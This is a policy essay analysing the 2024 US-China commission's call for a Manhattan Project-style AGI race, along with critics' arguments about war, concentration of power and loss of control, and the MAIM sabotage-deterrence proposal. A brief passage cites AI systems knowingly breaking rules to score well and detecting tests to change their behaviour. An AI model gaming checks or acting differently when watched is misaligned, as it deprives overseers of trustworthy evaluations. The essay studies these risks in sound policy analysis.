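Congress created the commission in October 2000, the month President Clinton signed the law that made normal trade with China permanent. Every year the commission reports on what the economic relationship means for American security. The four party leaders in the House and Senate each choose three of its twelve members. The commissioners cannot regulate anyone or fund a programme, and Congress can ignore them. Tong writes that they are known for "hawkish policy proposals" in the Reuters report *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*.

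None of the commission's twelve members in 2024 had made a career in AI research. They included a political scientist, a former senator, the head of a textile trade association, and Randall Schriver, a former assistant secretary of defence. Michael Kuiken, who told Axios that he had proposed the AGI idea to his colleagues, was a former national-security aide to Senator Chuck Schumer. Jacob Helberg was a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military.

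To prepare the report, the commissioners held six public hearings with 59 witnesses, travelled to Taiwan and Japan, and received classified briefings. All twelve then voted to approve it. The vote covered the whole report, which also deals with cheap parcels from China, biotechnology, batteries and Taiwan, so it doesn't show how much each commissioner cared about AGI. But they also agreed that the AGI programme was among the ten most important recommendations, so none of them can have thought it minor.

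Kuiken, who proposed an AGI programme, joined the commission after its main hearing on AI. That hearing, on 1 February 2024, was the only one of the six mainly about emerging technology. Its transcript, the USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), lists seven commissioners, and Kuiken is not among them. He had joined by the May hearing on trade, investment and technology, published as the USCC's *Key Economic Strategies for Leveling the U.S.-China Playing Field* (2024).

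Helberg, who co-chaired the February hearing, had set the tone by describing AI as "a factory for intelligence" that could find a flaw in an enemy's software or spot tanks in a satellite image. He argued that China, with four times America's population, would become the dominant power just by matching American productivity, so "parity means the West is losing". He told the hearing that the greatest risk was that Americans would underestimate how much intelligence would change military power.

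One witness, Jacob Stokes of CNAS, was more measured. He expected most of AI's changes to China's armed forces to be "incremental and narrow" in the near and medium term, though some later ones might be revolutionary. He also warned that Beijing publishes little about its military work and might surprise the United States with a breakthrough made in secret.

### What the commission asked for

The recommendation, about 130 words long, calls for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. The commissioners asked Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies "and others". They also asked it to have the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the government's purchasing system. They did not name a sum, an agency to run the programme or a date.

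The commission's definition of AGI has two parts that don't match. AGI is "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and it also "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second part sets a higher standard, close to what most writers call superintelligence. The programme would meet the first part once a machine could do an ordinary researcher's work, but to meet the second it would have to keep going until the machine outperformed everyone at every task, and by then people would find it much harder to check what it was doing.

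"Acquiring" is also unclear. Kuiken told Axios that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies and that the commissioners had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He noted that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also used contracts with industry.

He was largely right about the Manhattan Project. DuPont, for example, built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington. But an Army general was in charge, and the government owned both the plants and the bombs. Under a contract with an AI company, the government might own the finished model, rent it, or be the company's largest customer. The commissioners did not choose among these arrangements, though the choice would decide who could order the company to stop.

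Multiyear contracts would make it harder for the government to stop the project. Agencies normally receive money for one year at a time, but Congress makes exceptions for purchases such as submarines, because builders won't buy steel and hire welders without a longer commitment. A company planning a huge data centre would want the same commitment. The government usually has to pay a penalty for cancelling a multiyear contract, so a programme manager who wanted to stop after an alarming test result would have to consider that penalty as well as the delay.

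The same contracts could have been useful for safety, because a company can refuse a voluntary test without penalty but has to follow the terms of a government contract. Congress could have made payment depend on outside testing, or on a right to halt training if a model deceived its testers. The commissioners asked for neither. Their two actions were "among" those they recommended, so they may have had others in mind, but they did not list them. The report was current as of 11 October, thirteen days before Biden's memorandum, so they could not have drawn on the memorandum's tests.

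Elsewhere in the same report, the commission recommended detailed safeguards. It wanted Congress to require prior approval and "ongoing oversight" of Chinese involvement in American biotechnology companies, and the Commerce Department to explain certain export licences to Congress within 30 days. It also devoted a chapter to unsafe Chinese consumer goods. The commission evidently knew how to ask for supervision, and did so where the danger came from China.

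### How a DX rating works

The DX rating comes from the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which is based on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The government can rate an order for supplies DO or DX. With a few exceptions, a company must accept a rated order and deliver it on time, even if other customers have to wait. A DX order takes precedence over a DO order, and both take precedence over unrated orders. The company also passes the rating down its supply chain.

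Suppose a factory can make 100 large electrical transformers a year. A power company has ordered 70 of them, and the Army has ordered 30 with a DO rating. Then a data centre for the AGI programme orders 50 with a DX rating. If every customer needs delivery that year, the data centre gets its 50, the Army gets its 30, and the power company gets 20 and waits for the rest.

The Pentagon keeps the DX rating for a short list of programmes, which has included the Trident and Minuteman nuclear missiles. The recommendation would have given AGI the same priority. But it asked for the rating to cover "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", which could mean chips, cooling equipment, generators and much else. A top rating helps less as more things receive it. American planners learned this in the Second World War, when they gave out so many high ratings that they had to create new ones above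 them. General Leslie Groves secured the right to use the highest of these, AAA, in September 1942, just after he took over the Manhattan Project.

A DX rating can only speed a project up. It could get computers to alignment researchers sooner, if the programme employed any, but it cannot give anyone more time to examine a finished model. It also would not remove every delay. Helberg told Tong that energy was a significant bottleneck in training large models and suggested streamlining permits for data centres, which a priority rating would not do.

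### Racing from in front

The commissioners based their technology recommendations on a long USCC chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*. According to the chapter, the United States was ahead in advanced chips, total computing power, cloud computing and AI models, while China was having "mixed success". Each country had some advantages in data.

In 2024, the evidence that China trailed the United States in AI was fairly strong. A think tank estimated that Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. In February, more than a dozen industry insiders told The New York Times that Chinese companies were at least a year behind in generative AI. In April, the chairman of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, said they were at least two years behind. Many Chinese models were built on American ones that anyone could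 download. The commissioners also noted that censorship could hold Chinese models back, since companies had to submit thousands of questions that their chatbots would refuse to answer.

They also reported signs that the gap was closing. By June 2024, some analysts thought two Chinese models were about as good as OpenAI's GPT-4 by certain measures. China's share of the world's most elite AI researchers had risen from under 3% in 2019 to 12% in 2022, though 57% still worked in the United States.

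The AI pages lack evidence that China was trying to build AGI. They describe a 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, subsidies for chips, a network of data centres in the western provinces, and a campaign to use AI throughout the economy. All of this would help an AGI effort, but much of it would also make sense for a government that wanted better factories and more control over its citizens. Helberg nonetheless told Tong that "China is racing towards AGI" and that Americans must take this "extremely seriously". The journalist Garrison Lovely questioned the claim in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* on the day the report came out.

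The recommendation can make sense even if the United States is ahead, since a country with a lead may want to keep it. Helberg justified it by arguing that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. If he was right, a lead of a year or two would be worth protecting with public money.

But a lead can also be used for safety. Aschenbrenner had argued five months earlier that the United States needed a long lead so that it would have time to stop and check its systems. If the commission's findings were correct, the country already had some of that lead in 2024 and could have been cautious with less risk of falling behind than in a close race. The commissioners did not discuss using any of the lead this way. Their recommendation also did not mention guarding the laboratories, which Aschenbrenner thought essential, although they worried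 at length in the chapter about China gaining access to American technology through the cloud and open models.

Kuiken gave Axios the best reason for not relying on a lead. He had told the other commissioners that China could at any moment turn out to be more advanced than they thought, and that they should not count on the intelligence agencies to warn them. His view gained some support in January 2025, two months after the report, when the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many people in Washington by releasing a model that came close to the best American ones at reasoning.

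Kuiken's rule is hard to test, however. Someone who always assumes that China may be further ahead than it looks will want to race whether the evidence shows China two years or two months behind. He also applied the rule only to China. Someone equally worried about surprises from AI itself would assume that an American system might be more capable, or less obedient, than its makers believed, and would want better tests before a faster programme.

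### AI failure as a Chinese problem

In the chapter's AI pages and conclusions, the commissioners don't discuss people losing control of an AI system. They use the term "AGI" only in the recommendation, and they use "alignment" to mean making sure that Chinese science serves the Communist Party's priorities.

"AI safety" appears mainly in a text box on diplomacy. China had attended Britain's AI summit in November 2023, Biden and Xi had agreed that month to hold talks on the risks of advanced AI, and American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva in May 2024. The commissioners called China's participation "surface-level" and criticised its refusal to limit military AI. None of the chapter's recommendations deals with AI safety or with continuing the talks. The commissioners therefore proposed a race to AGI knowing that both governments were discussing the risks of advanced AI.

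The commissioners did write about military AI going wrong, but mostly as something that might hold China back. They noted that China's army has no data from recent wars of its own, so its AI might give commanders false assessments. They added that AI could hurry leaders into bad decisions during a crisis, and that an enemy could corrupt the data a system learns from. Experts in both countries had raised these last two concerns, which also apply to American forces, but in the chapter the commissioners use them to explain why Chinese leaders may be slow to trust AI with important military judgements.

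The commissioners cited a scholar who thought that Xi's habit of preferring his own judgement to a machine's could handicap the Chinese army in a crisis. That may be true if the machine is right, but the same habit would protect the army if the machine were wrong or had aims of its own. The commissioners also reported, without treating it as a weakness, that Chinese policy experts want to keep humans "in the loop" on nuclear weapons for safety reasons.

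In the same chapter, the commission also asked Congress to consider restricting or banning imports of autonomous humanoid robots with advanced "dexterity", "locomotion" and "intelligence" if Chinese entities controlled them. It feared what a Chinese company or the Chinese government could make such a robot do. An American AGI would remove that particular fear but leave the risk that nobody could control the machine.

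### Kuiken and Schriver are asked

In February 2025, Axios interviewed Kuiken and Schriver, who was by then the commission's vice chair. The interviewer said some people thought AGI could be dangerous because humans could lose control of it, and asked whether the commissioners thought those concerns were real and how they had factored them in.

Kuiken answered that he would "rather have the United States government with this capability" and would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week". He added that there were "definitely risks along the way", which people would have to face and talk about.

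The first part of this answers the different question of who should own AGI. Most Americans would probably agree with Kuiken on that. But if people cannot control the system, it matters much less which government paid for it. He could have argued that an elected government, with courts and a free press, would be more likely to notice a dangerous system and shut it down. That argument would have addressed control, though he would also have needed some reason to think the government would stop in the middle of a race.

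In the second part he accepts that there are risks, which is more than the report did, but he doesn't say how the commissioners had taken them into account. He spoke of conversations still to come, nearly three months after the commission had asked Congress for the programme. This suggests that loss of control had played little part in the decision. However, Axios edited and condensed the interview, so he may have said more, and the commissioners may have had discussions that weren't recorded.

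The interviewer then asked whether there should be stronger regulation, "especially if we're going to race toward AGI". Schriver replied that the Trump administration wanted to let companies get on with the work but was not "completely allergic to regulations". He said the lack of regulation did not concern him "at this point" and that he would be more concerned "if we were complacent and asleep at the switch as China surged ahead".

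Schriver was not asked directly about loss of control, at least in the printed version, so his answer shows only how he ranked the danger of too little regulation against the danger of falling behind, though he was clear about that ranking. His position is defensible if regulation can wait until a system looks dangerous. It is riskier if companies reach AGI quickly, because Congress takes years to write a law and agencies take more years to apply it.

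### What became of the Manhattan Project

Congress did not create the programme in the year after the report. Axios reported in February 2025 that lawmakers were busy with the budget while the commissioners were presenting their report to Congress and the administration. In its 2025 annual report, published that November, the commission called for another technological race, with a "Quantum First" national goal of gaining a useful lead in quantum computing by 2030.

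Some of the commission's people and language reached the executive branch. Trump made Helberg an under secretary of state in 2025. Energy Secretary Chris Wright spent much of that year describing the AI race as a second Manhattan Project. The comparison suited his department because it had inherited the original project's laboratories.

On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Energy Department, which runs it, is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's large scientific datasets, then train AI models and agents that can suggest hypotheses and run experiments. The order named fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors. By December the department had signed agreements with two dozen organisations,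 including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

The mission borrowed the commission's comparison to the Manhattan Project, but it uses AI to speed up science, and the order does not make building AGI a goal. It depends on funds that Congress provides and did not come with the new money or broad contracting powers the commission had wanted. Its results are easier to check than an AGI's would be, because a new alloy, for example, can be tested under stress. Loss of control could still arise on a smaller scale. The order told the department to review how well its laboratories could carry out experiments directed by AI, and an agent that controls laboratory equipment can do physical damage.

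Both the commission and Trump invoked the Manhattan Project for its speed, but the project also benefited from caution. The physicists who designed the first large reactor at Hanford wanted about 1,500 channels for uranium fuel. DuPont's engineers insisted on adding some 500 more in case the calculations were wrong, even though this made the reactor slower and more expensive to build in the middle of a war. When the reactor started up in September 1944, it shut itself down within days because the reaction produced xenon, a gas that absorbed the neutrons it needed. The engineers had not foreseen this problem, but the operators got the reactor running again by filling the extra channels with fuel.

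## Critics of the commission and the argument that racing defeats itself

The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the commission's report, which is nearly 800 pages long, and found no evidence for Jacob Helberg's claim that China was racing towards AGI.

### Was China racing?

Lovely was right about the technology chapter, where evidence of a Chinese crash programme for AGI would belong. In that chapter, the USCC commissioners listed military uses of AI that China was pursuing, such as unmanned vehicles, decision-making and "cognitive warfare". They also noted that China had built an atomic bomb by 1964 through a national programme, Project 596. These examples show that China wants military AI and can run a crash programme, but not that it was running one for AGI.

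The commissioners might have seen evidence of a Chinese AGI project in their classified briefings. But Kuiken defended the programme by arguing that China could turn out to be more advanced than they thought, which would be an odd argument from someone who already knew of such a project.

Lovely's own evidence that China was not racing was weaker. He cited the 2017 state plan, which aimed for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, or about $190 billion by his conversion. A commercial forecast put China's AI market in 2030 at $155 billion, so he thought Beijing expected ordinary industrial growth. But the plan came five years before ChatGPT, and a government that had since decided to race in secret would be unlikely to reveal it by changing a public target. A Communist Party document from July 2024 was better evidence. Lovely quoted Matt Sheehan, who called it the clearest sign yet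 that worries about AI safety had reached the top leadership.

Lovely also found that the commissioners referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and described OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model". These errors suggest that nobody with technical training read the draft closely, though the commissioners could still be right that AGI would change the balance of power. A technical reader might also have asked how the government would control an AGI.

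He compared the AI race to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and defence officials claimed that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. It turned out to have four, while the United States had dozens. Satellites could photograph missile sites, but the claim about AGI is harder to settle. A photograph of a Chinese data centre gives some idea of its computing power but doesn't show whether officials want it for AGI or for online shopping.

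Later evidence is mixed. The founder of DeepSeek has said that AGI is his goal, but a company can pursue AGI without its government doing so. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) concluded that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, judging by its public words and actions. The paper found neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, although it also cited a 2025 news report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. In its view, Washington was not racing consistently either, since it had loosened its controls on chip sales to China. The paper relied mostly on Western analysts, and a well-hidden programme would not show up in such evidence. Still, two years after Helberg spoke, there was little public evidence for his claim.

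Other critics attacked the comparison with the Manhattan Project. Thórisson (2024), in *Laughable Madness*, thought it absurd that a bit of extra funding could force AGI into existence, given that generative AI had taken 70 years to mature and scientists still had countless questions about human intelligence. He had a point about the analogy, because physicists had already discovered fission when the Manhattan Project began. But AI companies have since made rapid progress by spending far more on methods they don't fully understand, so his argument looks weaker now. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, thought American leadership in AGI was vital but the Manhattan Project was too narrow a model. They preferred the Apollo programme, which they saw as an effort by the whole of society.

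None of this would trouble someone who believes superintelligence is coming and will decide which country dominates the world. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman addressed people who hold that view.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument what supporters of a race to superintelligence believe, and try to show that these beliefs are reasons not to race. They say the case for racing depends on two beliefs. One is that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed rival. The other is that governments understand this and act rationally, above all to survive.

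If those beliefs are true, a race could start a war. If China's leaders see that an American project will soon be able to disable their nuclear missiles, they may prefer to attack American data centres and chip factories while their deterrent still works. They could use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, and hope that the war stays limited. They could instead try to keep up by stealing the technology, but the tight laboratory security that Aschenbrenner wanted would prevent that and make an attack more tempting.

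Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which America might avoid this danger. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then America would have no rival to race against. America might hide the project, but it would need huge data centres and a lot of electricity, and foreign spies would notice where the researchers went. Or China might hold off attacking because it thought it could win. That requires a close race, in which slowing down for safety would risk losing. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, whose plan depends on America having a long lead and using some of it to work on safety.

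The evidence that a losing state would attack is weak. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that fell behind regularly ended up fighting, but players in a war game don't have to live with the consequences.

The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is in general, but argue that a decisive advantage would make it both worse and more likely. It would be worse because a system able to defeat the world's strongest armies could also defeat its owner's. It would be more likely because a decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve extremely fast, before rivals can catch up or interfere. Researchers would then have very little time to check each new version, and methods that controlled one version might fail on the next. The race would also encourage governments to move money and computers from control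 research to building stronger systems.

The third danger is that, even if people keep control, a system that could defeat every foreign army would also give the few Americans who ran it power over Congress, the courts and the rest of the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman want a superintelligence to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers should. But designing one that way takes time and public debate, and a secret crash programme allows little of either.

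The third danger, concentration of power, fits awkwardly with their assumption that governments care above all about survival. A president who expected to control the superintelligence might not see that concentration as a harm, though the public would.

The main reason to race for superintelligence is the belief that it would be decisive. But anyone who believes this should also expect rivals to be desperate and control to be difficult, which makes racing more dangerous. Racing could still be rational, because not racing is dangerous too, and a government has to compare the two risks.

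### Two games

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a government that cares only about survival would race. In it, American officials think they have a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one. If they don't, they think there is a 20% chance that China will, which they consider just as bad, whether or not China controls it. They will build, because 10% is less than 20%. But an agreement with China could lower the 20%. If inspections convinced the officials that the chance was only 5%, say, they would stop for the same reason.

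The two countries' chances of keeping such an agreement depend on what kind of game they are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both kept it. Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is instead what they call a trust dilemma, in which each player would rather keep the agreement as long as the other does.

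These scores are invented to illustrate the difference. A country gets 100 if it alone has a superintelligence it controls, and 70 if neither country builds one. It gets 0 if the rival dominates it or if the race ends in disaster, meaning a ruinous war, a loss of control or the end of democracy. If both race, they are equally likely to win. In the first table, a race ends in disaster 10% of the time, so a country that races alone has an expected score of 90. The American score comes first.

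| Disaster risk 10% | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 70, 70 | 0, 90 |
| **America races** | 90, 0 | 45, 45 |

America does better by racing whatever China does. If China holds back, racing gets America 90 instead of 70, and if China races, it gets America 45 instead of 0. The same is true of China, so both race and get 45 each, although they could have had 70 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In the second table, half of all races end in disaster.

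| Disaster risk 50% | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 70, 70 | 0, 50 |
| **America races** | 50, 0 | 25, 25 |

Now America does better by holding back if China does, but by racing if China races. This is a trust dilemma. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it is at least 56% sure that its rival will. It needs to be 75% sure if the risk of disaster is 40%, but only about 27% sure if the risk is 70%. If the risk is below 30%, racing is the better choice however much the government trusts its rival.

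Katzke and Futerman argue that the more dangerous a race is, the less certain each side has to be that the other is keeping its word, so inspections can be imperfect. They explained this to a wider audience in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), which also advised Trump to begin by taking a strong stand against any attempt to build superintelligence, at home or abroad. The payoff table in their original paper seems to have two scores swapped. As printed, it shows a country doing better by holding back even when its rival races, which contradicts their text.

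Whether Lovely's objection matters also depends on the game. In the first, America should race whether or not China is racing, so evidence about China's plans changes nothing. In the second, that evidence may decide whether America should race. A highly public American programme could also persuade Beijing that America won't hold back, and so start the race that the commission thought was already under way.

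Both tables treat defeat and extinction as equally bad. Katzke and Futerman do the same, following a theory in which states care about their own survival first. The physicist Arthur Compton felt differently during the war and said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity with the first atomic test.

Suppose, like Compton, that losing control is worse than domination by the rival. Let winning be worth 100, domination by the rival 20 and losing control 0. Suppose also that a country racing alone has a 50% chance of losing control, but that the chance rises to 90% if two countries race because both hurry. If China races alone, the expected value for America is 10. If America races too, there is only a 10% chance of avoiding disaster, and America then has an even chance of winning, so the expected value falls to 6. A government with those beliefs should hold back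 even if it is certain that China is racing.

### Tegmark's suicide race

Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, responded to the commission the day after its report appeared, calling a race to AGI a "suicide race". Tegmark is a physicist and the president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology. He had used the phrase a month earlier, in an essay against what some in Washington call the entente strategy. The strategy's best-known supporter was Dario Amodei, who wanted a coalition of democracies to secure its chip supplies, develop powerful AI quickly and keep it from its adversaries. The coalition would then be militarily superior and offer to share the benefits with countries that joined it.

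Tegmark expected China to respond by racing too, and both sides to cut corners. He argued that an ordinary arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but in a suicide race both lose if either finishes, because people are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. In the tables' terms, he puts the chance of disaster close to 100%, which nearly eliminates both the rewards of racing and the need to trust China.

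His alternative therefore starts with each country setting its own safety standards for AI, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft, rather than with a treaty. Regulators would approve "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals, and would keep AGI off the market until its makers could show with numbers that it was safe. As an example, he cited a jet engine standard of less than one failure in a million hours. He argued that a country would adopt such standards in its own interest, whatever its rivals did, and that once America and China had both done so, they would have a shared reason to make other countries follow.

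A US ban would not protect Americans from an AGI that escapes in China, so even on Tegmark's view the United States would still need China to agree. If his term "tool AI" simply means AI that people can control, regulators are also left with the hardest decision, which is deciding which systems qualify. Even a harmless research assistant might help someone build a dangerous successor.

He overstates his case against the commission. He accuses it of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI is almost certainly controllable, but the commissioners didn't discuss whether it could be controlled. He also writes that leading experts agree there is no way to control such a system, whereas Katzke and Futerman found experts divided on how hard it would be.

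A bigger problem for Tegmark is that frightening people about AGI may not stop them from building it. Someone who expects to study a dangerous system safely in a laboratory may want to build it first to find out how dangerous it is. Warnings will only make that person hurry, unless the warnings are about the system escaping from the laboratory.

### What the 2026 paper adds

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung name three risks of racing: being overtaken by the rival, provoking a war and losing control. Like Katzke and Futerman, they argue that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home, but they use this argument mainly against Aschenbrenner.

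They are more doubtful about a deliberate attack. They write that policymakers may well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war with another over data centres that look harmless. They also find it unclear whether cyberattacks would stop a rival's programme. They think an attack becomes more likely if AI is visibly improving itself very quickly, and that rivalry over AI could add to the danger of a crisis over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips.

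Rendall and colleagues also describe how a war could start even if no one had a decisive advantage. Officials can count missiles and aircraft, but tests of AI are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same systems and each conclude that it was ahead and would win. Either might also fear a first strike that the other could not carry out. Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would be decisive, so people who reject that assumption can dismiss their argument, but they have less reason to dismiss the one made by Rendall and colleagues.

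On control, they cite the reports on the July 2026 break-ins as examples of AI systems knowingly breaking rules to score well. They also note that leading models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

The critics' most practical suggestion is that America could do safety research and give the results away, which requires neither trust nor a treaty. No country benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, they note, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the coded locks for nuclear weapons. If one country works out how to align AI and publishes the method, others will probably use it.

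The comparison with the locks is limited because a lock did not make a Soviet warhead more destructive, while a method that makes AI more obedient could make it more useful to an army. A hawk might refuse to share techniques that would give Chinese commanders more reliable weapons but accept sharing research on detecting deception, which would still be worth giving away.

### What a hawk can answer

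Most of the disagreement comes from how likely people think disaster is. Aschenbrenner believed that researchers could solve the alignment problem. If he is right and the total danger is about 10%, the race matches the first table, and neither side can rely on the other to hold back, however well they understand each other. Katzke and Futerman's argument requires the combined danger of war, loss of control and tyranny to be large enough that a government would rather nobody had superintelligence than have it alone, though loss of control need not be likely by itself. A hawk can accept most of their reasoning about speed and secrecy and still think the combined danger is too small.

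Nobody has measured that total. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, but such a system might still be stopped. CNAS's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that nobody knows whether AGI is possible or whether people could control it, and that officials should take precautions for that reason. Many hawks would accept the uncertainty but would also want precautions against China.

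A rival may also race regardless. Kuiken's rule that China might always be further ahead than it looks implies little trust in China, and a government with little trust in its rival races even in the second table. Katzke and Futerman reply that two rational governments would each see that the other has no reason to cheat. Their argument works only if both governments roughly agree about the danger. If Beijing thought the risk of disaster was 10% and Washington thought it was 50%, China would be in a prisoner's dilemma and America in a trust dilemma. China would race, and America would get nothing for holding back.

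Inspections are the usual answer to distrust, but countries avoid them when they reveal too much about their armed forces. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be easier to inspect than AI in general. A project would need data centres large enough for satellites to spot, and inspectors could check those without seeing military systems, provided the two were kept apart. But AI companies also use very large data centres to train the models they sell, so inspectors would have to decide when an ordinary product was becoming a superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman concede that their plan would be harder to carry out if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to bring superintelligence within reach of ordinary hardware in the long run, in which case a treaty would mainly delay it.

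The faster AI can improve, the more dangerous a race is, but the less time anyone has to respond after catching someone cheating on an agreement. Katzke and Futerman think the fear of war might be enough to enforce one. Fortune (2025) reported that Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks also opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, though their own plan relied partly on the threat of sabotage.

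Finally, AGI may spread slowly and never give anyone a decisive advantage, because companies and armies take years to adopt new technology and rivals copy it. Katzke and Futerman agree that in this case America would have no reason for a crash programme to build superintelligence, and they don't object to it seeking a general lead in technology. But this limits their argument against the commission, which claimed only that a lead in key technologies would "tip the balance of power". A hawk who wants better cyber weapons than China's but doesn't expect them to bring world domination can avoid the Manhattan Trap. Such a hawk still has to worry about rushed development, because an AI agent can break into a bank or a power grid long before it could defeat an army.

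## Superintelligence Strategy (March 2025): deterrence by threatened sabotage

Katzke and Futerman thought the fear of war might hold governments to an agreement not to build superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published on 5 March 2025, starts from that fear and leaves the agreement for later. They argue that the United States and China will naturally threaten to sabotage any attempt by the other to gain sole control of superintelligence, and that both should keep this threat credible so that neither tries. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other.

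### The authors

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. In 2023 it published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of scientists and executives, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which warned Congress in 2021 that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which labels data for training AI models and works for the Pentagon. In January 2025 he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the AI war.

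Officials who would have ignored a warning about rogue machines from Hendrycks alone had more reason to read one that Schmidt and Wang had also signed. Hendrycks presented the paper to AI safety readers in *On the rationality of deterring ASI* and to a national-security audience in the podcast *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). Unusually for the head of an AI safety organisation, he wanted America to deter rivals by building up its ability to hack data centres, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

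"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that the United States secure its own supply of drones and bring AI into its armed forces. Two of its authors had commercial interests in these areas. Schmidt had started a military drone company, and Wang was selling AI to the Pentagon.

### Success and failure both threaten the rival

The main concern in *Superintelligence Strategy* is what it calls an intelligence recursion. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defines this as "fully autonomous AI research and development", which resembles the automated research that Aschenbrenner expected to produce superintelligence.

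Suppose an American company starts a recursion and China finds out. If the Americans keep control of the result, they may soon have weapons that can disable China's nuclear forces. If they lose control, the system may kill Chinese people along with everyone else. China's leaders cannot accept either outcome, so they have a reason to stop the project before it finishes, whichever outcome is more likely. American leaders have the same reason to stop a Chinese project.

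A hawk who thinks misalignment is science fiction can still accept this argument, since the prospect of Chinese dominance is reason enough to sabotage a Chinese project. The fear of losing control matters more in two other situations. Britain might not mind American dominance, but an American accident could destroy Britain too, which is why Hendrycks and Khoja expect allies to be gravely concerned. And even if China believed an American promise never to use a superintelligence as a weapon, it would still have to fear an accident.

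*Superintelligence Strategy* also argues that governments should keep the risk of losing control near the limit Compton set for the first atomic test, rather than accept a risk of 10% or more. His limit was about three chances in a million of igniting the atmosphere, so a 10% risk would be more than 30,000 times higher. Nobody can estimate the danger of a recursion that precisely, so a government that took the limit literally would not start one.

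"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects a Manhattan Project for AGI because, as Katzke and Futerman had also argued, China would not stand by while America built a superintelligence. The commission that proposed such a project four months earlier had not discussed how China might respond. The paper is equally opposed to leaving AI companies alone and to relying on a voluntary moratorium, which nobody could enforce.

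### From spying to missiles

MAIM begins with each government spying on the other's chip purchases, data centres and AI scientists' work. Hendrycks and Khoja think a superpower can do this because leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings that are hard to put underground, and most laboratories have poor security.

A government that finds a dangerous project then has a ladder of responses:

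1. It secretly sabotages the work, for example by corrupting a training run so that the model turns out worse than its developers expected.
2. It attacks openly through computer networks, perhaps shutting down the power or cooling.
3. It bombs the data centres, which the authors regard as a last resort.
4. It attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Each step gives the rival a chance to stop and shows that the attacker is willing to go further.

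*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War as precedents for this kind of sabotage. But neither Iran nor Germany could sabotage its attackers' nuclear programmes in return, so these cases don't show that two rivals can deter each other this way.

To keep the threat credible, "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that governments develop the means of sabotage, explain to one another how they would escalate, and build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. It also suggests that the threat could persuade rivals to accept inspections, which could confirm that a suspicious data centre was only running a chatbot.

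Under MAIM, a country sabotages a rival's AI project before it succeeds, instead of retaliating after an attack as it would under nuclear deterrence (MAD). Hendrycks and Khoja therefore think MAIM doesn't need some things that MAD needs, such as weapons that survive a first strike or proof of who carried out an attack.

### What a state must accept at home

Hendrycks and Khoja say a government should avoid hardening its AI projects so much that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. America would therefore leave its most valuable laboratories within reach of Chinese sabotage, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted to seal them off. The threat of sabotage would help protect Americans from an accident at one of their own laboratories.

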